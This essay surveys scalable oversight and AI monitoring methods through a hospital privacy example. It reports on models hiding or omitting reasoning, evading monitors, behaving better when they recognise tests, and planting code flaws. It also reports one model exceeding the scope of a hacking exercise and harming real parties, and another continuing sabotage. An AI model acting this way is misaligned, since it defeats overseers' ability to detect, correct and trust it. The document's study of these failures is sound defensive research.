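Suppose one model, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. The other model, Bob, says which half is wrong, and Alice then has to divide that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. In theory, perfect debaters could let a judge limited to quick calculations settle a very wide range of questions this way. In the first experiment, which was much simpler, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image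 classifier, raising its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A hospital could use debate when its monitor is unsure about a disclosure. Suppose the assistant wants to tell Tom Walsh's colleague in billing that Tom will be away every third Tuesday until June. One copy of a strong model argues for sending the message because it contains only dates, which the colleague needs to plan the work. Another copy objects that the colleague handles the cancer clinic's invoices and might recognise the three-week cycle common in chemotherapy. The first replies that the colleague can already see all these dates in the shared rota, and the second answers that the rota stops at the end of March.

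The monitor can open the rota and see which debater is right. It didn't have to notice the link between the dates and chemotherapy itself. But if the rota runs until June, the monitor still has to judge whether a message that puts the dates together makes the pattern easier to spot, and it can't look that up in any record. Both debaters also need access to Tom's information, so the check creates new exposures of it.

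Another weakness is the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier work in which the debater on the wrong side built long, complicated arguments that the honest debater couldn't rebut simply.

### When debate helps a weak judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, with 128 two-choice questions for each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The paper compared debate to having the judge answer alone and to consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

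Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared less favourably with judges answering alone. When only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, debate helped every judge except Gemma, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. When nobody had extra information, as in maths and logic, debate helped the two middling judges slightly or not at all, and Gemma did better without it. These models are now old, but the result for articles probably still holds. If it can, a hospital should give its monitor the relevant record or list of permitted fields instead of having stronger models describe them.

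In another comparison, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the first model's answer, judges were much better at spotting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. A monitor that asks the assistant to justify a disclosure is like a judge who hears only the consultant, so it should give the assistant's explanation little weight.

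*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the same judge heard only the proposer's defence. Each score is the average of the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

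| Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No clear change | 82% | 31% |
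| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No clear change | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critique without checking it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate these causes from the models' general ability. The result is still a warning for hospitals, because the two judges that didn't benefit had 20 billion and 4 billion parameters, and a local monitor could easily be that small.

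A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals changed almost nothing. A hospital could therefore have a strong model criticise each doubtful message once and have the monitor check that objection. The hospital should first test on labelled disclosures whether the critic is more accurate than the monitor and whether the monitor really checks the objections. Adding a second model doesn't automatically help, as the failed attempts to add an auditor in Texas showed.

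In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the hospital could get similar accuracy by using the critic's verdict directly, if it trusted the critic. A separate judge matters most when the critic might mislead it, but nobody told the critics in this experiment to mislead the judge.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes using AI helpers to make difficult work easier for people to evaluate. It relies on a reward model, which learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate an output and then supplies the rewards for training another model. The method repeats this process:

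1. People rate outputs on a task they can easily judge, and a reward model trained on those ratings trains the first helper.
2. The helper assists people in rating outputs on a harder task, for example by summarising them or checking details.
3. A reward model trained on these assisted ratings trains a more capable system.
4. That system helps people evaluate the next, still harder task.

To train a privacy monitor, a hospital could start with an AI helper that lists every fact a message contains about a patient. Staff can easily check this list. A second helper could list what the recipient already knows. Staff could use both lists to judge whether the message reveals anything new, and their ratings could train the monitor.

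The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If neither checks how several messages fit together, staff may approve a series of dates that reveals Tom's treatment, and the monitor will learn to approve it too. The paper leaves open whether mistakes accumulate from one round to the next. In this example they easily could, because staff wouldn't see a fact that the first helper missed and would rate the disclosure as harmless.

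### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training asks how much a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher's imperfect labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual experiment:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They train a large model on labels that the small one produces.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

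The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model classifies 80% of disclosures correctly, the large model trained on its labels 86%, and the large model trained on correct labels 92%, then PGR is (86 − 80) / (92 − 80) = 0.5.

The student can outperform its teacher because it may already have the necessary knowledge from earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. It can also ignore random mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If a small model never marks "TCH" as an identifier, a larger model trained on its labels may learn to leave it unmarked too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced the experiment, examined how far students imitate their supervisors' errors.

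The method also becomes less effective as the capability gap between teacher and student widens, which is when a hospital would need it most. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily on an image benchmark as this gap grew. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and says that training the student for too long makes it copy the teacher's errors. Even when the method works, it improves the large model, which may be too slow or expensive to check every message.

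### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a strong model, the prover, to give answers that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. In a typical version for maths problems:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A prover with the opposite goal earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
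4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the game repeats.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found a conflict between solving school maths problems well and writing solutions that are easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the lost performance a legibility tax and avoids it by dividing the prover's work between a model that solves the problem and another that translates the solution into a form the verifier can check.

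A hospital could apply the idea of a checkable answer without training a model. It could require the assistant to attach to each message a list linking every fact to a database field and to the rule that lets the recipient see it. The monitor would then compare entries instead of interpreting a medical history. It would also need to confirm that the list is complete, since the assistant could leave a fact off the list.

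*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when small checks like these can justify accepting a stronger model's claim. If a claim has 20 requirements and at least one is false, checking one at random exposes the problem at least 5% of the time, however clever the model is. Software can check all 20, but each extra check is another chance to reject a proper message by mistake. If the monitor gets each check right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a proper message passes all 20 only about 82% of the time. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass each check. A database lookup can provide that limit, but a language model's opinion about what a colleague might infer can't.

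### How the chance of success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent. They gave each model a score for each role in each game, using the Elo system from chess. If E_G is the guard's score and E_H is the opponent's, the guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

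With equal scores, the guard wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9.1%.

Those scores measure skill at one particular game. The team also used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' replies, as a rough measure of general ability. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances of successful oversight:

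| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent from conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw that the opponent planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each supervised model then supervises a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 91% chance each would all succeed only about 75% of the time.

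These percentages come from lines fitted to the game results, and they don't predict how many leaks a privacy monitor would catch. The estimate for backdoor code is also hard to reconcile with the games, where even the strongest opponents did little better than 50% against the weakest guards.

Engels and colleagues argue that a model needs some minimum ability to play a game. Above that minimum, greater ability improves its play until it has mastered the game, after which more ability makes no difference. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is more intelligent than the other. A hospital should therefore try to give its monitor tasks that a small model can master.

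### People who have already seen the AI's answer

People can also supervise a more capable system badly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by copying them. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

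A second experiment gave 106 people more time and access to the web. They saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, knew that most but not all were correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had it.

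Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of the answer increased people's trust in all of it. The models were old and the questions were not about privacy, but a hospital can easily create the same conditions by showing a reviewer the assistant's explanation first. Having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the explanation would be safer. The same precaution may help an AI monitor, since other studies have also found confirmation bias in language models.

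### A statistical guarantee at deployment

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) presents a method meant for systems already in use. The method makes the system more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm stays near a chosen limit. It doesn't try to make each verdict correct.

The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is, U(a). One option, a₀, must be a safe default, such as sending nothing. Several weaker overseers also score every action. The method adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default:

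Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

It then chooses the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets the level of caution. Suppose the assistant is replying to Tom's colleague:

| Action | Usefulness | Overseers' total difference | Result if λ = 0 | Result if λ = 0.2 | Result if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that Tom has chemotherapy | 0.9 | 1.5 | **0.9** | 0.6 | −3.6 |
| Say only that he can't meet | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.74** | −0.1 |
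| Send nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |

After each action, the system updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable breach rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a breach raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. One breach therefore cancels out 19 safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in 20.

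The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ starts at 0 and the system always chooses the default when λ is at least 2, it commits at most αn + 2/η + 1 breaches in n actions, or 0.05n + 21 here.

#### What the guarantee requires

The default action must be harmless, the overseers must give every other action a score at least slightly different from the default's, and the system must learn after each action whether a breach occurred. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in this feedback weaken the guarantee only moderately.

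They tested the method on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each solution. Always using the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but let through a flawed solution in 55.0% of them. Always using the simplest one solved 12.0% and let through no flaws. With a 5% limit, the method solved 14.3% and let through flaws in 5.0%.

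The method kept the flaw rate within its limit, but the overseers contributed little. Choosing the thorough solution at random for about 9% of the problems and the simplest one for the rest would also give a flaw rate of 5.0% and would solve about 13.5% of them. The overseers therefore led to only about two more solved problems out of 300. Most of the control came from telling the system, after each choice, whether it had picked a flawed solution.

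A hospital usually doesn't get that information. If the assistant sends a message that lets a colleague work out Tom's diagnosis, and nobody notices, the system records a safe action and becomes less cautious. If staff discovered only half the breaches, the true rate could settle near 10% while the recorded rate stayed at 5%. Sending nothing can also cause harm by delaying a patient's care.

Breaches are also too rare for a 5% limit to be useful. In the earlier example, the agents attempted 20 violations in 10,000 messages a day, a rate of 0.2%. With a limit of 0.02%, the formula would allow up to 2 + 21 = 23 breaches on the first day, more than the agents attempted. Over 30 days, it would allow up to 81 breaches, compared with 600 attempts, so the guarantee becomes meaningful only over a longer period. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

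### Whether laboratories use these methods

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, wrote in October that there was no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. A laboratory may already use them privately, or may have announced such a use since October. AI companies do use AI to monitor AI. For example, Anthropic uses a classifier to screen its coding agent's commands. But a hospital that wants to use debate or a similar method has no public record of how the method performs outside experiments.

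Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Most messages between a hospital's agents are hard to oversee mainly because there are so many of them, and a weak monitor can help with that even if it can't match the assistant's reasoning.

### Matching a record and judging an inference

How much the assistant's greater ability matters depends on what the hospital asks the monitor to check.

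| Question for the monitor | What it needs | How much a more capable assistant matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message contain Tom's record number? | The number and the message | Very little, unless the assistant disguises the number |
| Does every listed fact come from a permitted field? | The list, the database and the rules | Very little, if the list is complete |
| Does the message reveal the diagnosis in other words? | The diagnosis and a good grasp of language | Somewhat |
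| Could the colleague work out the diagnosis? | The colleague's knowledge and the ability to make the same inference | A great deal |

A small program can answer the first two questions as well as a large model, because they have definite answers and the monitor has all the information it needs to find them. On the last question, greater capability can keep improving performance. A stronger system may connect Tom's dates with a parking request and a clinic timetable, while a weaker monitor misses the connection and treats all three as harmless.

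Wen and Li's re-identification tests show how large this difference can be. The best attacker identified far more people from the same masked interviews than the weakest did. Web search may explain part of that gap, but a monitor on an isolated hospital computer wouldn't have web search either.

The hospital can avoid some of these judgements by changing the rule. If the assistant may tell colleagues only whether Tom is free at a time they ask about, the monitor doesn't need to predict what they could infer from a list of his absences. It can check the reply against the one time in the request and block anything else. The colleague could still build that list by asking about each Tuesday separately, so the hospital would need to limit repeated requests. Some people with a good reason to see the whole schedule would have to ask Tom.

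## Shared errors and hidden reasoning as limits on AI monitors

A hospital that doubts its monitor could run a second one on the same messages. The second monitor adds protection only if it catches violations that the first misses, and its overall recall is a poor predictor of whether it does.

Suppose each monitor misses 4% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. If their misses have a correlation of r instead, the share that both miss is

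m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is each monitor's miss rate. With m = 4% and r = 0.5, this is 0.0016 + 0.5 × 0.0384 = 0.0208, or about 2.1%. The second monitor then misses 52% of the violations that get past the first. If the agents attempt 20 violations a day, as in the earlier examples, the correlation makes the following difference over 30 days.

| Correlation between misses | Share both monitors miss | Violations that get out in 30 days |
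|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.12% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.08% | 12 |
| 1 | 4% | 24 |

Even two unrelated monitors can make correlated errors, because some violations are hard for any monitor to detect. Suppose 90% of violations state a diagnosis plainly, and each monitor misses 1% of these. The other 10% only hint at the diagnosis, and each monitor misses 31% of them. Each monitor then misses 4% of all violations. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss the same 0.97% of all violations, about six times the 0.16% found by multiplying 4% by 4%.

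### How much models' errors overlap

Language models may share more errors than this, because they learn from similar text in similar ways. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of the overlap. It starts from the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is

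(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

For two monitors with equal miss rates, tested on a set of violations, this number equals r in the formula above. The team's full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The team then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The judges, which had no answer key, gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high scores. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51%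 on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

Earlier studies had shown that models favour their own output, so a common precaution was to use a different model as the judge. These results suggest that using a different model isn't enough if the two are similar. Shared errors alone could explain the bias, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it correct. By the same logic, a monitor built on the assistant's own model will tend to pass disclosures that the assistant wrongly treated as harmless. The bias was also stronger in small judges. The four with fewer than 10 billion parameters had correlations of 0.60–0.65, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the three largest.

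More capable models also make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the overlap in errors grew with accuracy even after they allowed for chance agreement. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These results come from exam questions and models that are now old, so a hospital can't use them to determine how similarly two current models would judge a disclosure. But they give no reason to assume that two capable models fail independently.

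Similarity between models also matters in training. When a small model labelled the training data for a larger one, the larger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different errors. A hospital that trains its monitor on another model's labels should therefore avoid using a closely related model to produce them.

### Making the second check different

The easiest remedy is to buy the second monitor from another developer. This should remove mistakes specific to one company's training, but not the overlap in mistakes that Goel and colleagues found between developers. In the Texas study, where four language models shared 20.3% of misses, voting helped very little.

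The hospital can measure how many misses the monitors share on its own labelled violations. If each monitor misses 12 out of 300, independent monitors would share about 0.5 misses on average, while a correlation of 0.5 would produce about six. A sample of 300 is usually large enough to distinguish these two cases, but not to reliably distinguish independence from a correlation of 0.1, which would produce between one and two shared misses.

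Human reviewers also share errors, though perhaps fewer. The clinicians' miss rates in the 2008 study of nursing notes imply a correlation of roughly 0.16 between their misses.

Fixed rules can be more useful alongside a model than their recall suggests. A second model with 96% recall, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, catches 48% of the violations the first one misses. A rule that catches 48% of all violations would do as well if its misses were independent of the first model's. They usually aren't independent, because rules and models both do worst on hints and paraphrases. But a rule that blocks record numbers from leaving the care team still works when a message contains instructions that mislead a language model, because the rule doesn't interpret the text.

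Giving the monitor information that the supervised system lacks probably helps most, because that information can correct an error every model would otherwise make. Suppose the assistant knows only that Tom Walsh's colleague works in billing, while the monitor also has a record that another agent told the colleague about Tom's parking space near the cancer ward. The monitor could then reject a list of Tuesday absences even if it ran on the same model as the assistant. The Texas results support this, since naming local identifiers in the prompt helped far more than extra passes did. But the monitor then holds more private data, so the hospital should add only the facts that its rules need.

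### When a system reasons without writing it down

Suppose the assistant is about to tell the colleague which Tuesdays Tom will miss, and its reasoning trace includes the sentence, "The colleague asked why he's away, and the dates will make that obvious." A monitor that reads the trace can see this inference, but one that reads only the message has to work out what the dates reveal, which is the kind of judgement where a more capable assistant has the greatest advantage. Without the trace, staff investigating a leak also lose their best evidence of whether it was a mistake.

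According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or reasoning trace) can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

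Researchers never expected this advantage to be permanent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a new and fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI found, encouragingly, that models still had surprisingly little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade.

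AISI followed this up in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do maths problems without writing any working, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The problems it solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

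Another group tested Astra on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the horizon is probably 15–40 minutes, but could possibly be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model came close to the top of the scale. The same group had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

These times measure the difficulty of test problems, so they don't show how often a model hides anything. But a person would probably need only a minute or two to connect Tom's dates with a parking space and a chemotherapy cycle. A model that can solve maths problems that take a person 40 minutes without using notes can presumably make that connection the same way, and its trace might contain nothing for the monitor to find.

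UK AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that had access only to their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

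#### Why reasoning becomes less visible

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what affects how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a score of 10 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase its control over the written reasoning, as could training on text produced by other models.

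OpenAI acknowledges that the two measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. The finding about perplexity is still troubling, because lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the same relationship and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. A model's reasoning can disappear without anyone deciding to hide it. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that OpenAI says this was not intentional.

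Developers may be able to reverse part of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. It worked on all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from ordinary models. However, more informative reasoning may still be incomplete, and a hospital can't add this stage to a model it only rents.

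Visible reasoning is also useful only if the monitor can interpret it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions, all necessary for this kind of monitoring. One is that the monitor detects the harm in what it reads. A small local model might fail that condition even when the reasoning trace is accurate.

Losing the reasoning trace matters when the hospital's rules require a monitor to judge what a message was meant to reveal. A check for Tom's record number works just as well without the trace, as does a check that compares each fact in a message with a list of permitted fields. A hospital that relies on such checks may even be slightly better off without traces, because they often contain personal data themselves.

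### Models that recognise tests

The hospital also relies on testing, but a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way in real use. Suppose the assistant leaks in 5% of real requests, recognises half of the planted ones as tests, and never leaks in those. The hospital would measure a leak rate of 2.5%. The monitor, also a language model, might be stricter with a message that looks like a test.

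A dispute about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to rule out that models behave better because they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of an AISI hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both organisations had far more evidence than a hospital would have about its vendor's model.

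A hospital's best available check is to compare the leak rate in planted tests with the rate staff find in a random sample of real messages. If the real rate is clearly higher, the tests are too recognisable or too easy. The sample must be large because real leaks are rare.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its safety argument that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that differ from what the developer intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight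 to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and concerned catastrophes rather than harms like a leaked diagnosis, but its reasoning is still relevant to a hospital. If a model is judged safe because its capabilities are limited, that judgment has to be re-examined for each new model. Limited capabilities also don't protect privacy, because disclosing a diagnosis takes hardly any capability.

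### Who checks the monitor

If the hospital can't fully trust its monitor, it could have another AI check the monitor, but then someone has to check that AI. Adding more models still leaves the last one unchecked, and each added model is less useful because it shares errors with the others.

The dependence becomes circular when an AI helps to build its own overseer. Suppose the same model runs the assistant, writes the monitor's prompt and labels the test set. If the model doesn't recognise "TCH" as an identifier, it will leave it out of both the prompt and the labels. If the test set contains 1,000 identifiers and the model overlooks 40 of them in this way, the monitor could miss the same 40 and still score 100%, even if no part of the system is malicious.

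*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a slower version of the problem. A model already in use could weaken a company's safeguards, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. UK AISI has tested whether current models would do such a thing deliberately. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused to help with safety research. When researchers placed a model partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 never did. Because the sabotage had already begun in these tests, the 7% figure isn't an estimate of how often Mythos Preview sabotages ordinary work.

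In some training runs, OpenAI accidentally let the AI graders that scored a model's work see its written reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader. OpenAI's analysis presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis and adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

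The usual reply to the regress is that the chain of checkers can end in something people can examine directly, rather than in another model.

#### Fixed code

A simple program, such as the gate that compares a user's role with a document's label, doesn't need another AI to check it, because engineers can read and test all of its code, even if an AI wrote it. People still have to check the labels. Fixed code suits the rules whose violation would do the most harm, such as those governing which systems may ever receive a complete chart.

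#### Sampled human audit

People can't read everything, but they can check a random sample of the monitor's decisions. UK AISI did something similar with an AI monitor that looked for cheating in its tests. The researchers compared the monitor's results with examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it might have missed some cases. This comparison couldn't test whether the monitor caught cheating too subtle for people to notice, because the examples didn't include any.

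Sampling would also quickly reveal a monitor that had stopped working, but not one that had become slightly worse. If staff read 600 random messages that the monitor released and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.5%. With 9,900 messages released a day, a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 50 violations a day. In the earlier example the true number was two, or 0.02%, and staff would have to read about 15,000 messages without finding a violation to confirm a rate that low.

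#### An outside auditor

An outside auditor may look in places the organisation did not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search for tests in which Claude had unexpectedly reached the open internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered those while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no further incidents of similar severity. In this broader search, Claude was still reviewing the conduct of Claude models.

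The value of an auditor's approval depends on the terms of its review. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, though METR reports no redactions or changed conclusions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw much more non-public data. Anthropic could still redact that data, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A hospital should give its auditor at least the same right to disclose redactions and their bearing on the findings.

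*Lessons from External Review* suggests that an auditor also needs basic information about what it is reviewing. Its six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models couldn't scheme, but they had to guess at basic matters such as what counted as severe harm and where the company would use the model. A hospital can avoid this by giving its auditor a definition of a violation, a map of every channel and a record of the monitor's past errors. The reviewers also recommend stating how long a safety argument remains valid. A hospital's safety argument should expire whenever the vendor replaces the assistant's underlying model, even if the next audit is months away.
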